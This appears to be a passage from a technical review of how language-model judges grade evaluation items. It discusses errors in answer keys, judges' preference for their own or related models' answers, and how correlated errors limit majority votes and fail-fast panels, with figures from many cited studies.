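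That stubbornness would be useful if the reference answer were wrong, which happens even when experts write it. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. They avoided a model judge because it would have been another source of error, and instead asked for numerical answers that a program could compare with the experts' solutions. At first they marked GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems where the experts, when consulted, found subtle errors in their own solutions. The model's answer was right in all of these cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50. Two other prompts had left a convention open, so the team had to accept more than one answer.

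When a strong model disagrees with a key, someone should check the key. But rechecking just the answers marked wrong can only raise that model's score. To be fair, the reviewer should also check some answers that matched, since a model can make the same mistake as the expert who wrote the key, and then regrade every candidate model with the corrected key.

New trick questions carry the same risk, because the intended answer usually comes from the model that wrote the question. A judge can solve the question before seeing the intended answer. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that answering first helped judges catch wrong answers when their own answer was right, but made them reject correct answers when their own was wrong. A mismatch between the two answers is therefore enough reason to ask a person, but not to fail the item.

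### Reasons before the verdict

A language model writes its reply in order, so an explanation that comes after the verdict cannot influence the verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested judges with and without an explanation before the verdict. Most did worse on easy comparisons without the explanation. On hard comparisons, weaker models often did much worse without it, while a few of the strongest did as well or slightly better. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found a clear benefit in small models, which averaged 84.5 on a multilingual test with reasoning and 75.6 without.

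More reasoning is not always better. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's exam task, lowering the reasoning effort from medium to low changed accuracy by only 0.1 points on average. But those judges were given the correct answer, so their task required less reasoning than judging a new riddle does.

Decision models are classifiers that read a rubric and return a probability for each permitted answer, without writing any reasoning. Rao and Callison-Burch compared two of them, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All five graded the same 5,003 pairs of a piece of work and a criterion, drawn from seven benchmarks with human labels. In the main runs, Jev was significantly more accurate in 4 of 27 comparisons and significantly less accurate in 4. The Decider was ahead in 8 and behind in 5. Across the main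 runs and a second set that put the whole rubric in one prompt, the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models and took 5 to 350 times as long.

Rao and Callison-Burch found that these very different judges often made the same mistakes. On the 84 scale verdicts where Jev was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. Passing a decision model's uncertain verdicts to a language model saved money, but with the inexpensive language models it never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points. When judges of such different designs give the same wrong answer, the rubric or the human labels are worth rechecking.

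For large batches of simple checks, a decision model may be enough. But it cannot fill in the middle column of the trick-question table, so a person who doubts a verdict has nothing to check. Written reasons can contradict the verdict. Dev and colleagues saw this so often with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one benchmark that they replaced it with Claude Opus 4.5. Reading a few dozen explanations beside their verdicts is a quick way to find such contradictions.

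### Unreadable verdicts

A judge asked to give reasons can also hit its output limit before it gives a verdict. In Anand's experiments, reasoning models returned empty replies when the limit was only large enough for a score. In one comparison, a judge returned so many empty replies that Anand had to drop it, along with 12 of the 50 questions.

The worst response to an unreadable verdict is to silently replace it with a real one. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better, for up to three rounds of rebuttal. When they paired the small model Qwen3-1.7B with the much stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 32 percentage points between the first round and the final decision. But their program counted every unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A, and in later rounds it replaced unreadable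 verdicts with the previous verdict. They saved neither the raw replies nor a record of which ones the program could read.

A gain like that can appear without any persuasion. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time when its verdict is readable, 40% of its first-round verdicts are unreadable, and A is the better answer in half of all pairs. First-round accuracy is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 68%. If every later verdict is readable, accuracy rises to 80% even if the judge ignores its opponent. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate this effect from real deliberation without rerunning the experiment.

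They recommend keeping the raw outputs, the parser's success rate, the rule for handling failures and the verdict from each round. For a batch of new test questions, if the judge's reply is unreadable, the program can ask once more, then send the item to a person if the second reply is also unreadable.

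## Choosing judges that are independent of the work they grade

In the trick-question study, GPT-4.1 judged items from all eight candidate models. These were GPT-4.1 itself, o3 and o4-mini from the same developer, and models from other developers, such as DeepSeek's Reasoner.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to grade its own output higher than other judges grade it. Family preference is the same tendency towards the output of closely related models, usually from the same developer. Either can raise a candidate model's score even if its work is no better than its rivals'.

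### Separating bias from quality

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, rather than because it is biased. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer doctors' questions and rank all the answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a rival's in 99.4% of comparisons. The other seven judges also ranked its answers highly, putting them in second place on average.

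Tasks with checkable answers offer one way to separate bias from quality. Chen and colleagues (2025) used them to distinguish harmful self-preference from cases where the judge's own answer was better, as *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) notes. If a judge prefers its own solution to a maths problem and the answer key confirms that solution, the preference is justified. It is a sign of bias if the judge often prefers its own wrong solution to a rival's correct one, and makes that mistake less often when the wrong solution is another model's.

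New trick questions have no answer key, so the evaluator has to test for self-preference by having different judges grade the same items. Suppose GPT-4.1 passes 60% of its own items and outside judges pass 40% of them. Item quality cannot explain the 20-point gap, but GPT-4.1 may be lenient with every model's items. If GPT-4.1 passes 45% of the other models' items and the outside judges pass 35% of those, general leniency accounts for 10 of the 20 points and self-preference for the other 10.

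This comparison shows that a judge scores its own work differently than outside judges do, but it doesn't show which scores are right. A model that has learned an obscure medical fact may include it in an answer and then credit it when judging, while judges that haven't learned the fact mark the answer down. The same thing would happen if the model had learned a false claim. Telling these cases apart requires human experts or an answer key.

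### Eight models ranking medical answers

Ansari and colleagues used 620 questions that practising US doctors had submitted to the medical platform OpenEvidence. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family, each answered every question once. Each model then judged all eight answers to every question, in random order and without model names. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, and ranked the eight from best to worst without ties.

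The main measure was Answer Rank Bias:

Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the seven outside judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

Rank 1 is the best, so a positive value means that the judge favours its own answer. If other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is 2. General leniency can't affect this measure, because a judge can move one answer up only by moving another down. The researchers also corrected the ranks for position bias.

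All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The first two columns of numbers in the table can be calculated from the published win rates and mean ranks.

| Judge | Average place it gave its own answers | Average place outside judges gave them | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
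| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

The two Qwen models ranked their own answers low, so counting wins would not have revealed their bias. Outside judges already ranked Claude Opus 5's answers second, so its measured bias could hardly have exceeded 1, however strongly it favored its own work. The table therefore doesn't reliably show which judge is the most biased.

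A judge's raw scores and its rankings can give different impressions of how it treats its own work. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than outside judges did, which would look like a bias against itself to an evaluator who saw only the scores. Yet it ranked those answers above 93.7% of rival answers, probably because it scores all answers strictly.

Hiding the models' names from the judges did not prevent the bias. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names on 200 of the questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. The judges are therefore probably responding to something in the answers, such as style, formatting or the kind of evidence. The bias was also similar without the rubric, at 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions.

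Doctors have not yet finished grading the answers, so we don't know how often a judge was right to rank its own answer higher than the other judges did.

### Preference for related models

An evaluator might try to avoid self-preference by choosing a different model from the same family to judge the answers. Awuni and colleagues tested this with four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. No model judged its own answers. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared every pair of families' answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. Each comparison split one point between the two answers, and each answer got half a point if the judge's choice changed with the order.

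The gap between the average points a judge gives its own family's answers and the average it gives other families' answers is an obvious measure of bias, but it is confounded by the strength of the answers. Across the four families, the gap had a correlation of 0.95 with answer strength. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620 points on average and the other families' answers 0.460, a gap of 0.160. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.497 and the others 0.501, a gap of −0.004. Qwen also wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest, so these gaps alone don't show that the Qwen judge is biased or that the Yi judge is fair.

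A short calculation shows why. The average support that judge family *j* gives candidate family *c* is

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b(c) + g(j, c)

where b(c) is the general strength of the candidate family and g(j, c) is the extra support it gets from this particular judge. Both terms add up to zero over the four candidate families, and g also adds up to zero over the four judges. For a family *f*, the two possible comparisons then give:

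- **Same judge, different candidates:** 4/3 × [b(f) + g(f, f)]
- **Same candidate, different judges:** 4/3 × g(f, f)

Only the second is unaffected by the candidate's strength. The other three judges gave Qwen's answers 0.544 points and Yi's 0.421, so each family got 0.076 more from its own judge. After this correction, all four families showed a preference, from 0.034 for Llama to 0.084 for Gemma, with an average of 0.067. On a subset of pairs with human labels, adjusting for which answer people preferred barely changed the effect.

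Familiarity may explain much of judges' preference for answers from their own model family. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the text before it. Awuni and colleagues found that judges from the same family as the model that wrote an answer gave its average token about twice the probability that judges from other families did. Adjusting for how predictable the text was to the judge reduced the family effect by 61%. This fits the finding that bias in the medical study hardly depended on names, though it does not prove that familiarity causes the preference.

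If familiarity matters, models from different developers may be less independent than their developers' names suggest. Awuni and colleagues mention the related problem of "preference leakage", in which the judge overlaps with the source of the synthetic training data.

### Judges that mark down their own work

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found that some models prefer other models' answers to their own. They had 20 models answer 100 general questions, then had GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro score each answer out of 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other.

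Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equally good one, once in each order. The researchers measured how often it chose its own answer both times, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often the same judge picked a given answer in both orders when other models had written the two answers. Without the baseline, a judge that chooses mostly by position would appear biased against its own answers, because it rarely picks any answer in both orders.

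Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, for a bias of 0.307. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 19.3% and 42.2%, for a bias of −0.229.

Seven of the 20 models failed a basic test of judging, so their figures mean little. They picked the better of two clearly unequal answers less than 80% of the time, and four of them did hardly better than chance. Of the 13 that passed, six favoured their own answers by more than 0.08, four disfavoured them by more than 0.08, and three were in between.

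The negative results may also come partly from how the study defined equal quality. If GPT-5 and Gemini overrated Claude's answers, the supposedly equal rivals would be better, and any good judge would choose them. The baseline does not correct for this because it uses only other models' answers. Ansari and colleagues' measure is less prone to this problem because it compares seven outside judges on the same answer.

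Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by having the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won the majority of the five choices was the winner. This cut the bias by an average of 31.5% in four models where it was high. Most of the gain came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The bias of the other three fell by less than a fifth on average. Asking for an explanation before the verdict sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

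The judges in the medical study also had five criteria, but their rankings of the answers didn't have to follow their scores. That may be why the rubric didn't help there. For test items, a judge's overall impression has less influence when a program computes the verdict from the separate criteria than when the judge issues its own final PASS or FAIL.

### Why some studies find little or no bias

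*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven models respond to requests that put children at risk. Three of the seven, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, were also the judges. The researchers compared the failure rates from each judge and saw no strong sign that judges favoured models from their own family.

A more sensitive analysis of the panel's verdicts, a regression on 7,489 individual verdicts that adjusted for each judge's strictness and each candidate's general tendency to fail, did find that judges favored their own family. The odds that a judge would call a response unacceptable were about 30% lower if the response came from a model in the judge's own family. If an unrelated judge would fail a response 30% of the time, a related judge would fail it about 23% of the time.

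This was too small to change the overall comparison, since the models' failure rates ranged from 2% to 58%. The panel could still seem biased, because Claude Opus 4.6 carried 70% of the weight in the final score and the two Claude models had the lowest failure rates. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues therefore recalculated the results without Opus as a judge, and Opus still had a relatively low failure rate.

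Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, found no family effect in the scoring of health advice from three models in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. For each model, they compared the scores that judges from its family gave its answers with the scores those judges gave the other answers to the same question, then adjusted for the scores from people and from the remaining judges. The difference was never more than 0.035 standard deviations, well within the range expected by chance.

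That result is weak evidence about judges that grade well. On this task, the average correlation was only 0.093 between a judge's scores and human scores, and 0.180 between two judges' scores. If the scores were largely noise, even a real preference would have been hard to detect.

The size of the bias depends on the task too. The eight models in the medical study also judged 200 sets of simulated consultations between a doctor and a patient. Their average bias, measured the same way, was 0.53 to 0.62 places, about half as large as for single answers. GPT-5.6 Sol's bias fell from 2.94 places to an average of 0.89. On the single questions, the bias varied much less between medical specialties than between judges. It ranged from 0.91 places in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine.

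The form of the verdict probably matters too. A ranking forces the judge to separate answers that are almost equal, so a slight preference can move an answer several places, but it changes a pass-or-fail verdict only if the item is close to the boundary. CAREBench, which uses a cut-off to label scores acceptable or unacceptable, is therefore a better guide to the trick-question study than the medical rankings.

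### The overlap in the trick-question study

For the study by Weatherhead and colleagues, the table groups the first attempts by how the candidate was related to the judging panel.

| Relation to the panel | Candidate models and items passed, out of 32 each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Also a judge | GPT-4.1 (6), o4-mini (9), Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (9) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Same developer as two judges | o3 (8) | 8 of 32 (25%) |
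| Unrelated | Claude 3.7 (7), DeepSeek Reasoner (8), Llama 3.3 70B (8), Llama 4 Maverick (4) | 27 of 128 (21%) |

The models that also served as judges had a pass rate 4 percentage points higher than the unrelated ones. With so few items, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −7 to +15 points, even assuming the items are independent, so the data are compatible with either no bias or a large one. The pass rates also depend on the quality of the items as well as any bias, so a proper test would compare the three judges' separate verdicts on the same items.

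The fail-fast rule limits the damage that a lenient judge can do. Even if GPT-4.1 passed its own item, either of the other two judges could still fail it.

A judge that is lenient toward its own work weakens a panel of three, even when any one judge can reject an item. Suppose each judge catches a faulty item 70% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that all three pass it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%. If one of the judges wrote the item and never fails its own work, the probability rises to 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If an OpenAI model wrote the item, both OpenAI judges might be lenient. Only Gemini would then be likely to reject it, and the probability would rise to 30%. Judges often make the same mistakes, so the real figures would differ.

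The rule gives no such protection against a judge that grades its own work too harshly. A model with the negative bias that Yang and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 could get its own sound items rejected even if no other judge agreed.

A model is probably least suited to judging its own work on novelty, because the verdict depends partly on the judge's memory. If a model writes an old riddle without recognising it, it may well fail to recognise it when judging it. The copy would then pass even if the model had no preference for its own style.

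### Using models from outside the tested group

The simplest precaution is to use judges that are neither among the models being tested nor closely related to them. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) did this in *MISLEADQA*, where they built a set of multiple-choice questions with misleading background passages. They used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to screen the questions, and tested six open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families.

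The screening went as follows:

1. Both screeners checked all 1,100 candidate questions against six criteria, such as whether the sources supported each answer and whether only one option was correct.
2. GPT-6 Astra flagged 118 questions and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 239. They agreed on 91, so 266 questions had at least one flag.
3. A person reviewed all 266, kept 155, excluded 64, marked 44 for revision and sent 3 for further verification.
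4. A later review held back the 47 unresolved questions and 3 that the person had first kept. Two more were missing from the final set, which left 984.

Two people then checked each of 150 questions from the main part of the final set, and both approved 149. Their check was narrower than the screeners' because they took the source facts as correct and did not fully assess the wrong options.

The person kept 58% of the flagged questions. A fail-fast rule like the one in the trick-question study would have discarded all 266. The screeners in MisleadQA only had to point out possible faults, so their mistaken flags took up a person's time but didn't remove any good questions.

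Even these screeners were not fully independent. GPT-6 Astra had helped to word some of the passages, although it did the screening in a fresh session with no record of that work. It flagged half as many questions as Claude did. It may have been lenient towards its own wording, or Claude may have been stricter in general, and many of the flags were mistaken. On one of the four sources of questions, GPT-6 Astra flagged more than Claude, 72 against 62. As with the medical scores, we can't tell a judge's bias from its strictness using totals alone.

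Outside judges are easy to find when the candidates are small open-weight models, because stronger models are available from other developers. There are fewer options when evaluating the leading models, because the best judges are usually the candidates themselves or models related to them. Ansari and colleagues recommend using judges from several families and reporting each judge's results separately.

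An evaluator can also recalculate the scores without the related judge, as Krishna-Kumar and colleagues did. Under a fail-fast rule, where any judge can veto an item, the evaluator has to remove that judge's verdicts for every candidate. If the evaluator removed Gemini's verdicts only from Gemini's own items, two judges could veto those items while three could veto all others, and Gemini's pass rate could rise for that reason alone.

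## Combining the verdicts of several judges

Suppose two judges pass a new trick question and one fails it. The question fails under the fail-fast rule that Weatherhead and colleagues used, but passes under a majority vote. So two panels can have different pass rates even if their judges gave the same verdicts on the same questions.

| Rule | How it works | Error it reduces | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
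| Majority vote | The verdict of most judges stands | Isolated mistakes in either direction | A lone judge that spots a real fault loses the vote |
| Average | The panel's score is the mean of the judges' scores | Random scatter in the scores | One extreme score moves the result |
| Median | The panel's score is the middle one | The pull of one extreme score | With three judges, it discards two of the scores |
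| Weighting | Better judges count for more | Mistakes by weak judges | Someone has to find out which judges are better |
| Fail-fast | Any one judge can fail the item | Wrong passes | Wrong failures accumulate |

If three judges score an essay 7, 8 and 0, the average is 5 and the median is 7. *RoPoLL*, by Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, shows that a single faulty judge can pull the usual pooled score arbitrarily far from the truth on an unbounded scale. For this reason, *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, takes the median of three judges' essay scores.

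None of these rules removes a bias that all the judges share. If every judge scores long essays a point too high, the average and the median will also be a point too high. Mukherjee and colleagues tested averaging on answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. They measured how closely the average score of up to five judges matched the average of two human raters, and used a third rater as the benchmark. On a criterion with checkable requirements, the average of just two judges matched the two raters better than the third rater did.

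On linguistic acceptability and hallucination, which the paper classes as subjective, each extra judge helped less than the one before. If that trend continued, an unlimited number of similar judges would reach a correlation with the two raters of about 0.40 for acceptability and 0.43 for hallucination. The third rater reached about 0.43 and 0.44, so adding judges of the same kind would not quite close the gap.

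### The Condorcet argument

The usual case for majority voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. If every voter is right more than half the time on a yes/no question, and the voters err independently, then a larger panel is more accurate and approaches certainty as it grows. With three judges who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right with probability

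0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%

If nine judges err independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 90.1% of the time. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 35.2% with three judges and 26.7% with nine.

A judge that is good on average can still be worse than chance on a particular kind of item, and adding votes would then make the verdicts on those items less accurate. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 18 models check whether research reports and coding sessions met specific requirements. Accuracy varied with the kind of requirement. In the coding sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a balanced accuracy of 87.8% on requirements about planning but 72.1% on those about tool use. Majority voting made the verdicts more reliable overall, with diminishing returns.

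Judges are independent if, for a given true answer, one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Language models often aren't independent because they tend to choose the same wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

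Those models were answering questions, but the problem affects judging too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge tends to mark a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself. Judges on a panel who share a misconception will therefore tend to pass the same bad items.

### How many independent judges a panel is worth

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how far model judges fall short of independence. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the more plausible of two accounts of what happened between two observations. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

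On MNLI, each of the nine judges was wrong 28% to 36% of the time. In a simulation, independent judges with the same error rates reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote, but the real panel reached only 72.0%. Some items are harder for all judges, which makes their errors coincide, but difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, so a unanimous verdict is weaker evidence than it seems.

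The effective number of judges puts this loss into a single figure. It is the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much as the panel's does. Suppose there are k judges, each judge's error has variance v, and the mean correlation between two judges' errors is r. The variance of the panel's average error is then

(v / k) × (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For n independent judges it would be v / n. Setting the two equal gives

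n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Kohli scored each verdict 1 if wrong and 0 if right, and found a mean correlation of 0.391 between judges on MNLI. At that correlation, nine judges are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones, and three would be worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.391) = 1.68. Adding more judges can't raise the number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.56. Two judges with the same correlation are worth only 1.44 independent ones, so such a pair from the panel wouldn't do as well as all nine.

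The results were similar on other datasets, where the nine judges were equivalent to 2.35 independent judges on SNLI, 2.48 on AlphaNLI and 1.99 on RewardBench, a set of paired chatbot answers. Asking the judges to reason step by step on MNLI raised the correlation between them to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Choosing judges from different developers reduced the correlation between them only slightly. The mean correlation was 0.389 for judges from different developers and 0.047 higher for judges from the same developer. The most closely correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.603), came from different developers. Using judges from different developers may still limit self-preference, but it does not make their errors independent.

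The problem persists with newer models. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on items from the same three datasets. By the same formula, the panel was worth between 1.97 and 2.23 judges. They also compared the split of the panel's votes on each item with the split among 100 people. By that measure, the panel did about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human labels, so the effective number depends partly on what the panel is meant to reproduce.

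If the three judges in the trick-question study had errors correlated at 0.391, they would be worth 1.68 independent judges. Nobody has measured the correlation for that panel, and Kohli's figure comes from classification tasks rather than the grading of new riddles. It is a reasonable first guess for a panel with no human labels, but an evaluator who has labels can calculate the panel's actual correlation.

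### A panel or its best member

On Kohli's datasets, the panel barely beat its best member once and lost to it twice.

| Dataset | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Prediction for nine independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

However, an evaluator can't simply use the best judge, because identifying it requires labelled items. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI, but on MNLI it scored 68.3%, 3.7 points below the panel.

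*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made an influential early argument for panels. Its panel of three small models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4. Kohli describes this work as comparing the panel with an average judge, but the paper's tables list every member. On three question-answering datasets, the panel agreed with human graders about as well as its best member did. The panel's kappa was 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867, compared with 0.749, 0.902 and 0.873 for the best member, which was not always the same model.

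Verga and colleagues report a larger advantage over GPT-4, whose kappas on the three datasets were only 0.627, 0.841 and 0.830. GPT-4 was a weak judge on this task, partly because of the prompt. Adding an instruction not to overthink raised its kappa on the first dataset to 0.725.

The fairest way to compare a panel with a single judge is to pick the best judge on one set of labelled items and test it against the panel on another. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, did this in seven settings where they could measure accuracy. The full panel was more accurate in three and the single judge in four. The panel's largest lead was 4.2 points, on judging whether the reasoning behind a maths answer was valid, and the single judge's largest lead was 1.5 points. Panels can have a much larger advantage. *GPBam* cites a study of German exam scripts in which pooling three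 models raised agreement with expert marks by up to 0.15 over the best member, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more.

With a few hundred labelled items, an evaluator can test each judge and the panel, then use whichever does best. Without labels, a small panel is a sensible precaution against picking a poor judge. There is little reason to use a large one, since five of Kohli's judges already had 90% of the effective number of judges that all nine had.

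### Weighting judges and changing the panel

Kohli also tried to close the gap between the real panel and the independent one with better aggregation. One method weighted each judge by its accuracy on labelled items. Another, Dawid–Skene, estimates each judge's error rates without labels, from the pattern of agreement among the judges. The best result was on AlphaNLI, where Dawid–Skene raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%, closing 11% of the gap. On MNLI it did worse than a plain majority vote. Dawid–Skene assumes independent errors, so when several judges make the same mistake, it can count their agreement as evidence of reliability.

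A method that weighted judges by the correlations between their errors was less stable. It closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but fell 2.5 points below the majority vote on AlphaNLI.

More specialised methods may do better. *Who can we trust?* estimates how reliable each judge is from pairwise comparisons, without human labels, and reports better agreement with people than existing methods on several text-generation benchmarks. *CARE* (2026) models hidden influences that affect all the judges, such as a preference for long or formal answers. Kohli expects this approach to face the same limit but did not test it. If every judge gives the same wrong verdict, neither method can correct it by reweighting the judges.

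Replacing a panel's judges can help more than reweighting them. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and swapped out at most two. On each of four datasets, some swap raised the panel's accuracy, by 0.1 to 1.1 points, and made the judges' errors more diverse. The removed judges ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy, and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. A weaker judge that makes different mistakes can therefore help a panel more than a stronger one that repeats the mistakes of the others. Li and colleagues chose and tested the panels on the same items, though, so the gains may be smaller on new ones.

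### Asking one model several times

Repeated votes by a single model are easier to arrange, but their errors are even more alike. Yang and colleagues had individual models vote several times on which of two answers was better. They raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, so that the votes could differ. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons, the correlation between votes was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models.

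By Kohli's formula, five votes from a Qwen3 model are worth at most 1.05 independent votes, and five from a MiniMax model at most 1.37. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, a gain of about eight comparisons out of 419. Under Condorcet's prediction, its accuracy would instead have fallen to 43% with five votes if they were independent.

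Predictions of these repeated votes' accuracy on LLMBar were typically off by 7.8 points when they assumed the votes were independent, and by 0.8 when they allowed for the correlation. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than independence would predict. Repeating a call can average out random variation in a judge's verdicts, but it can't correct a mistake the model makes nearly every time.

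### What the fail-fast rule costs

Under the fail-fast rule in the trick-question study, an item failed if any of the three judges failed it on any of the four criteria, so one mistaken fail among twelve verdicts was enough to reject a valid item. Suppose each verdict on a valid item has a 3% chance of being a mistaken fail. If all the errors are independent, the item fails with probability 1 − 0.97¹² ≈ 31%. If the three judges always err together, but errors on different criteria are independent, the probability is 1 − 0.97⁴ ≈ 11%.

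Judges are more likely to all miss a fault when their errors are correlated. Suppose each judge catches a certain fault 80% of the time. Three independent judges all miss it with probability 0.2³ = 0.8%, but if they always err together, they all miss it 20% of the time, the same as a single judge.

Real panels fall somewhere in between. The middle column of the table uses a simple model with a correlation of 0.391, in which the three judges share a single verdict in 39.1% of cases and err independently in the rest. The table uses invented rates of 3% and 80% and treats errors on different criteria as independent throughout.

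| Rule and error | Independent judges | Correlation 0.391 | Judges always err together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-fast: valid items failed | 31% | 24% | 11% |
| Fail-fast: faults missed | 0.8% | 8.3% | 20% |
| Majority on each criterion: valid items failed | 1.1% | 5.2% | 11% |
| Majority on each criterion: faults missed | 10% | 14% | 20% |

At the middle correlation, fail-fast misses about ten times as many faults as it would with independent judges, and it still rejects almost a quarter of the valid items. It may be the right choice if a bad item would do serious harm and new items are easy to generate. If the aim is to estimate how often a model writes valid items, the valid items that fail-fast rejects lower the score. With independent judges, a model that wrote only valid items would score 69%.

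A majority rule also has to specify whether the judges vote on each criterion or on the overall verdict, because the results can differ. Suppose one judge fails an item only for clarity, another fails it only for complexity, and the third passes it. The item passes a vote on each criterion, since at least two of the three judges are satisfied on every one, but it fails a vote on overall verdicts by two to one. With the rates in the table and independent judges, voting on overall verdicts would reject 3.6% of valid items instead of 1.1%.

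*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) shows the same trade-off with real judges. Panels of three judges checked claims against evidence that supported them, refuted them or conflicted. In almost half of the cases where the majority wrongly took a side on conflicting evidence, one judge had recognised the conflict but was outvoted. When one verdict of "conflicting" was enough to decide the panel's verdict, the panel recognised 89.3% of the conflicts, but its accuracy on the clear-cut claims was 67.0%, compared with 78.0% for a single judge.

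### How many vetoes to require

A panel can also require more than one objection, but fewer than a majority, to reject an item. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested this on programming feedback in *Beyond Consensus*. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and each model then judged the feedback from all 14, including its own. People labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid.

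Most judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy can be high despite this, because a judge that accepted all the feedback as valid would be right 92.5% of the time. The strictest judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback but recognised only 83.8% of the valid feedback.

These judges are so lenient that a majority rarely rejects a bad item. A simple majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. The best rule Jain and colleagues found was to fail an item when at least four of the 14 judges objected. It caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and passed 95.5% of the valid feedback. Across the six labelled models, the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback fell from 4.8 to 2.8 percentage points.

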